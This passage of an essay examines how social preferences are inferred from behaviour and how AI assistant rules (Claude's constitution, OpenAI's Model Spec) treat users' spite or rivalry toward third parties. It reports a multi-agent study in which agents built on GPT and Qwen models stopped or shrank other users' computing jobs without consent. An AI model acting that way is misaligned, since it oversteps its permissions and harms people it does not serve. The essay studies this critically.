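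The angles therefore help to predict where cars will go, but they probably don't measure how much drivers care about each other. In one merge, a driver who would not make room looked selfish after two seconds, more prosocial by the fifth second as he dropped back, and selfish again once the other car had merged. People's concern for strangers probably doesn't change that fast, and he may have noticed the other car late. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the rest, but a driver whose lane is about to end has to push in however much she cares about other people. We can't tell urgency from rivalry unless the data also include the same person in other situations.

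*SocialTraj* (2025), which applies Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to recordings from another highway, illustrates the problem. In its example of a merge, the estimated angle of the driver who gives way rises to about 135 degrees, which the paper calls strong altruism. But on the usual scale, an angle above 90 degrees puts a negative weight on the driver's own reward, which would mean she was trying to make herself worse off. She more likely slowed down to avoid a crash. *SocialDriveGen* similarly argues that a single angle can fail to distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone including herself, from a selfish one.

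Experiments with money avoid some of this difficulty because the researchers know the payoffs. Stanley and colleagues showed both people's points on the screen, so they had to infer only how each student weighed them. (Related research infers how people weigh moral values instead of other people, but Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method only in simulations.)

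*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026), the largest recent study of real people, casts doubt on the idea that a person's altruism is fixed. It analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games, where players choose in each round how much of their money to put into a common pot. Contributing benefits the group but costs the contributor. The researchers assumed that a player has several possible reward functions and may switch between them from one round to the next. Two reward functions, one cooperative and one not, were enough to describe the data well.

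Some players cooperated throughout and others never did, but 21.4 per cent changed their apparent intention in 39 to 48 per cent of rounds. A single λ for each player in this last group would be an average that described their behaviour in hardly any round.

Hausladen and colleagues argue that switching is a distinct way of making decisions rather than noise. This is hard to establish, since a player who tossed a coin before each round would look much like a switcher. Switchers also responded only weakly to what others contributed, and they made up 41 per cent of players in seven-round games but none in thirty-round games. Many may still have been learning how the game worked. The two reward functions are also not weights on other people's payoffs. A selfish player may contribute early to keep others contributing, and the method would record this as a cooperative intention.

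None of these studies both infers what people want for themselves and compares how the same people behave in different groups, as the theorem requires. Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that such data often arise naturally, and a restaurant with rotating shifts would be an obvious source. But cooks who work together for months come to like some colleagues more than others. An observer learning from their shifts would have to include a separate altruism level for each pair of cooks, which the theorem does not cover.

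## AI assistants asked to serve spite, envy or rivalry

Developers train today's AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to give answers that people rate highly and that follow written principles. Unlike Robbie, these assistants do not estimate how altruistic each person is or add up people's utilities. Alice's feelings about Bob therefore affect an assistant mainly through what she asks it to do. Raters' feelings also affect it, because raters may reward answers that are kind or cruel to someone outside the conversation.

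### Ratings and written principles

Developers usually train an assistant by having raters compare pairs of answers and training a separate model to predict which they will prefer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that this model scores highly. Suppose Alice wants a birthday toast for Bob, and raters prefer a funny, cruel draft to a dull, kind one. Their choice doesn't show whether they enjoyed the cruelty or put up with it for the jokes. The developer could find out by adding a draft that is both funny and kind, which makes this problem easier than separating Alice's affection from her envy. But someone has to think of making that comparison, and the raters don't include Bob, the target of the cruelty.

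Written principles can correct for what raters overlook. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude directly in training, to create artificial examples and to rank answers. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave.

OpenAI has also tested a model that ranks answers by how well they follow the Spec. In a 2025 comparison, its rankings matched people's own views about 80 per cent of the time. But OpenAI had earlier trained the model on human preference data, and thought this had probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the text alone would produce rankings people accept. The figure is also an average over many topics, so it doesn't show how often people agree with the model about requests that would hurt somebody.

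Both companies admit that their assistants don't always behave as the documents describe. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Rules about people outside the conversation

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) uses "principals" for those on whose behalf Claude should act: Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and users. It says Claude should give weight to other people's interests, but not to their instructions. When a user's wishes conflict with other people's well-being, Claude should do what is "most beneficial", like a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others.

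The two halves of that advice can conflict. If building codes allow it, a contractor will build Alice an extension that spoils Bob's view, even if Bob loses more than she gains. Someone looking for the most beneficial action might refuse. Askell and Carlsmith list many things to weigh, including how likely and severe a harm is, whether the person at risk consented, and whether Claude would cause the harm directly. But they also warn against refusing reasonable requests and lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance. In everyday cases, they probably want Claude to act more like the contractor.

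OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Concern for outsiders predates the reorganisation, since OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already aimed to prevent serious harm "to users or others".

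Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged. He regrets that users can now override a principle about controlling the side effects of a model's actions, which could include effects on other people. The change may make little practical difference, because users already had considerable control over side effects.

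OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions within the rules, even if some people dislike the result. It does not ask them to weigh everyone's interests and do whatever is best overall. In a March 2026 explanation of its approach, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

Both companies accept the core of Harsanyi's view, that goodwill towards one person creates no duty to help them hurt another. But Harsanyi excluded wishes because of their motive, while the companies' rules depend more on the harm a request would do. Suppose Alice wants fake reviews that will ruin Bob's restaurant so that she can take his customers. She is greedy rather than malicious, so Harsanyi would count her wish and rely on the losses to Bob and his customers to outweigh it. An assistant should simply refuse. If she instead wants help writing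 a furious letter to Bob that she will burn unsent, her wish is hostile but harms nobody, so an assistant can help.

The developers also differ from Harsanyi, who would give Bob's interests the same weight as Alice's. An assistant works for Alice, and Bob's interests limit what it may do for her. In this respect it resembles a Robbie loyal to its owner, except that the developers want it to be loyal only to her acceptable aims.

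### Ruining a colleague's reputation

Suppose Alice asks an assistant to help her ruin the reputation of her colleague Carol. If she wants it to invent accusations, it should clearly refuse. Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should not help with defamatory claims about real people, or assist anyone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others. OpenAI's rules should also lead to a refusal, since the damage to Carol is foreseeable.

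An accurate complaint could damage Carol just as badly. If Carol took credit for Alice's work, Alice may report her out of fairness, envy or spite, and the complaint could be identical in each case. An assistant that refused to help would fail someone with a legitimate grievance. If Alice adds that she wants Carol to suffer, the assistant has a reason to be more careful with the same complaint, but people would then get more help by hiding their spite than by being honest about mixed feelings. It would be better to judge the complaint mainly by whether it is true and whether it goes to someone who needs to know.

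OpenAI's updated Spec discusses a related case, in which a user might later regret sending an angry email. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model can point this out and help the user reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Harsanyi was more willing to act on such predictions. The doctor in his example could simply give Ron the right medicine, while a model following the Spec would tell Ron the facts and let him choose.

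This protects Alice from her own haste, but if she thinks it over and still wants to send something cruel, the assistant has to rely on the rules about harm to protect Carol.

### Outshining a sibling

Alice and her brother Bob are both giving speeches at their cousin's wedding, and Alice wants hers to be the one that people remember. This is lawful, and the only harm to Bob may be that his speech compares less well with hers. An assistant can help her write a better speech, and neither company's rules suggest that it should first ask whether she is competing with him. If it told her that envy was unattractive, it would be moralising in a way that Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid.

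The case is different if Alice wants to make Bob's speech worse. She might ask for a message that gives him the wrong starting time, which would deceive him in order to harm him. A joke about his divorce is harder to judge, because it could be affectionate teasing or a public humiliation depending on how Bob feels about it, and the assistant has only Alice's account of his feelings. Askell and Carlsmith hold uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour, so Claude should be more hesitant to suggest such a joke than to polish one Alice has written.

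An assistant can therefore serve part of Alice's rivalry without knowing how strong it is. It helps her succeed and declines to make Bob fail, although she may care only about the gap between them. But the rules allow a very successful speech, even though it could upset Bob more than a weak joke about him would.

### Giving away one's savings

Suppose that Alice wants to give her savings to a friend. The gift would cost her 10 units of well-being and bring the friend 8, and her caring factor towards him is 1.5. Her utility then rises by

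−10 + 1.5 × 8 = 2

and the friend gains too, so both of them want the transfer although their total well-being falls. A planner who counted only well-being would stop it.

The developers' rules favour letting Alice make the gift. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives, even decisions that may harm their interests. Claude can express concern about a risky personal venture, but the decision belongs to the user. OpenAI's position is that an assistant should warn people without overriding them, which supports the same conclusion. An assistant might ask how Alice will pay her rent, and then help her arrange the gift.

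The request is harder to handle if the friend is pressuring Alice, or is a swindler she has never met. If she has children who depend on the money, they are third parties whose interests also count. Claude should also consider a user's "long-term flourishing", but Askell and Carlsmith don't specify how heavily to weigh it against a clear wish to be generous. An assistant that understood flourishing as Alice's own comfort and security would discourage almost every large sacrifice, including ones she would never regret.

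The rules thus treat kind and hostile wishes differently, as Harsanyi did in 1977, rather than excluding both, as Dworkin did. This is reasonable when an assistant serves one person who is giving her own money to a friend. Nobody is adding up different people's preferences, so her affection for her friend can't count twice.

### When each user has a separate agent

Bob may have an assistant too. If both siblings ask for a more impressive speech, each may spend longer on it without getting ahead, as in the race to buy better cars. Neither assistant would have broken a rule or helped its user badly. Only someone acting for both siblings would have reason to suggest that they stop competing.

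In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when people with different goals each send an agent to use a shared resource. They ran up to five models through 77 scenarios in four settings. In each scenario, they compared a single coordinator that served every user with a team of agents that each served one user and could message one another. They also tested teams whose agents could not message one another.

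In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, and each told an agent only how important their own jobs were. In a second, four programmers each wanted a correction added to a shared project before a deadline. In a third, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to move a routine patient and find them another time. The table gives results for two Claude models. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The other figures are percentages of the best achievable value.

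| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programming project | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Excessive loyalty to users does not seem to explain most of the gap. In the computing task, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often had all the facts they needed but booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

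Some agents did act against other users. In the computing task, agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, apparently because the agents freed resources for more valuable work. A planner who cared only about total value might welcome this, but a researcher whose computing job was stopped probably would not. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's.

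The fourth setting involved group orders and bookings, and some of its scenarios resemble Alice's gift. One user might ask to pay more than an even share of the lodging so the others could pay less. Other users made ordinary requests, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator fulfilled the request about twice as often as the team did. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request.

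These agents often acted before reading their messages. In nearly every run, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs and made agents read all their messages before ordering. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when the runs were repeated without this change. For Sonnet 5 teams, the figures were 62 and 30 per cent.

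Better instructions and organisation helped elsewhere too. Clearer booking rules raised the clinic teams to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5, well above their coordinators. In the computing task, adding a leader agent with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. So giving each user an agent need not make the group worse off.

The experiment is better evidence about coordination than about rivalry, because the computing users wanted their own jobs done and none asked for a competitor's job to fail. A coordinator can look for a good compromise among users like that. If Alice also told it that she wanted Bob to finish last, it would have to decide whether her wish should affect the schedule, which is the problem Robbie faced.

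### Standards suited to a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes an approach that would avoid this problem. Assistants would follow standards suited to their role instead of inferring and adding up preferences, partly because preferences don't capture everything people value. The people an AI system affects would negotiate and agree on its standards. People who disagree about how to live may still agree on what an assistant should refuse to do.

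The contractor in Claude's constitution illustrates the idea. Clients may want a bigger house because they need it or to annoy the neighbours, and the contractor can follow the safety codes without finding out which. Similarly, an assistant can refuse to invent accusations against Carol without knowing whether Alice is a sadist, a rival or actually fond of her. This is an advantage over Robbie, which would need to know Alice's motives.

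But somebody still has to choose the standards, and existing roles have conflicting ones. A divorce lawyer is supposed to get her client a larger share at the other spouse's expense, while a mediator is supposed to be fair to both. A general-purpose assistant may have to do the work of either. If Alice asks for help negotiating with Bob over their mother's house, saying that it should be a good assistant doesn't settle whether it should favor Alice or be fair to both.

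At present, AI companies decide what their assistants will refuse to do. OpenAI says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason to give users a lot of freedom, but deciding which harms justify a refusal is also a moral judgement, though a narrower one. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) add that its rules don't replace users' legal, professional and ethical obligations. This leaves Alice responsible for how she treats Bob in cases the rules don't cover, though that may do little to protect him.

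Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that the choice should not belong to the companies alone. OpenAI has taken small steps in this direction by comparing its rankings with people's views and, as Constantin reports, by asking the public where they disagree with the new Spec. But negotiation can bring back the preferences that the standards were meant to control. If most people despise some group, they may agree on standards that give its members little protection, and Dworkin's objection to counting the majority's contempt would apply again. Companies also have a commercial reason to listen first to their customers, who may not include Carol.
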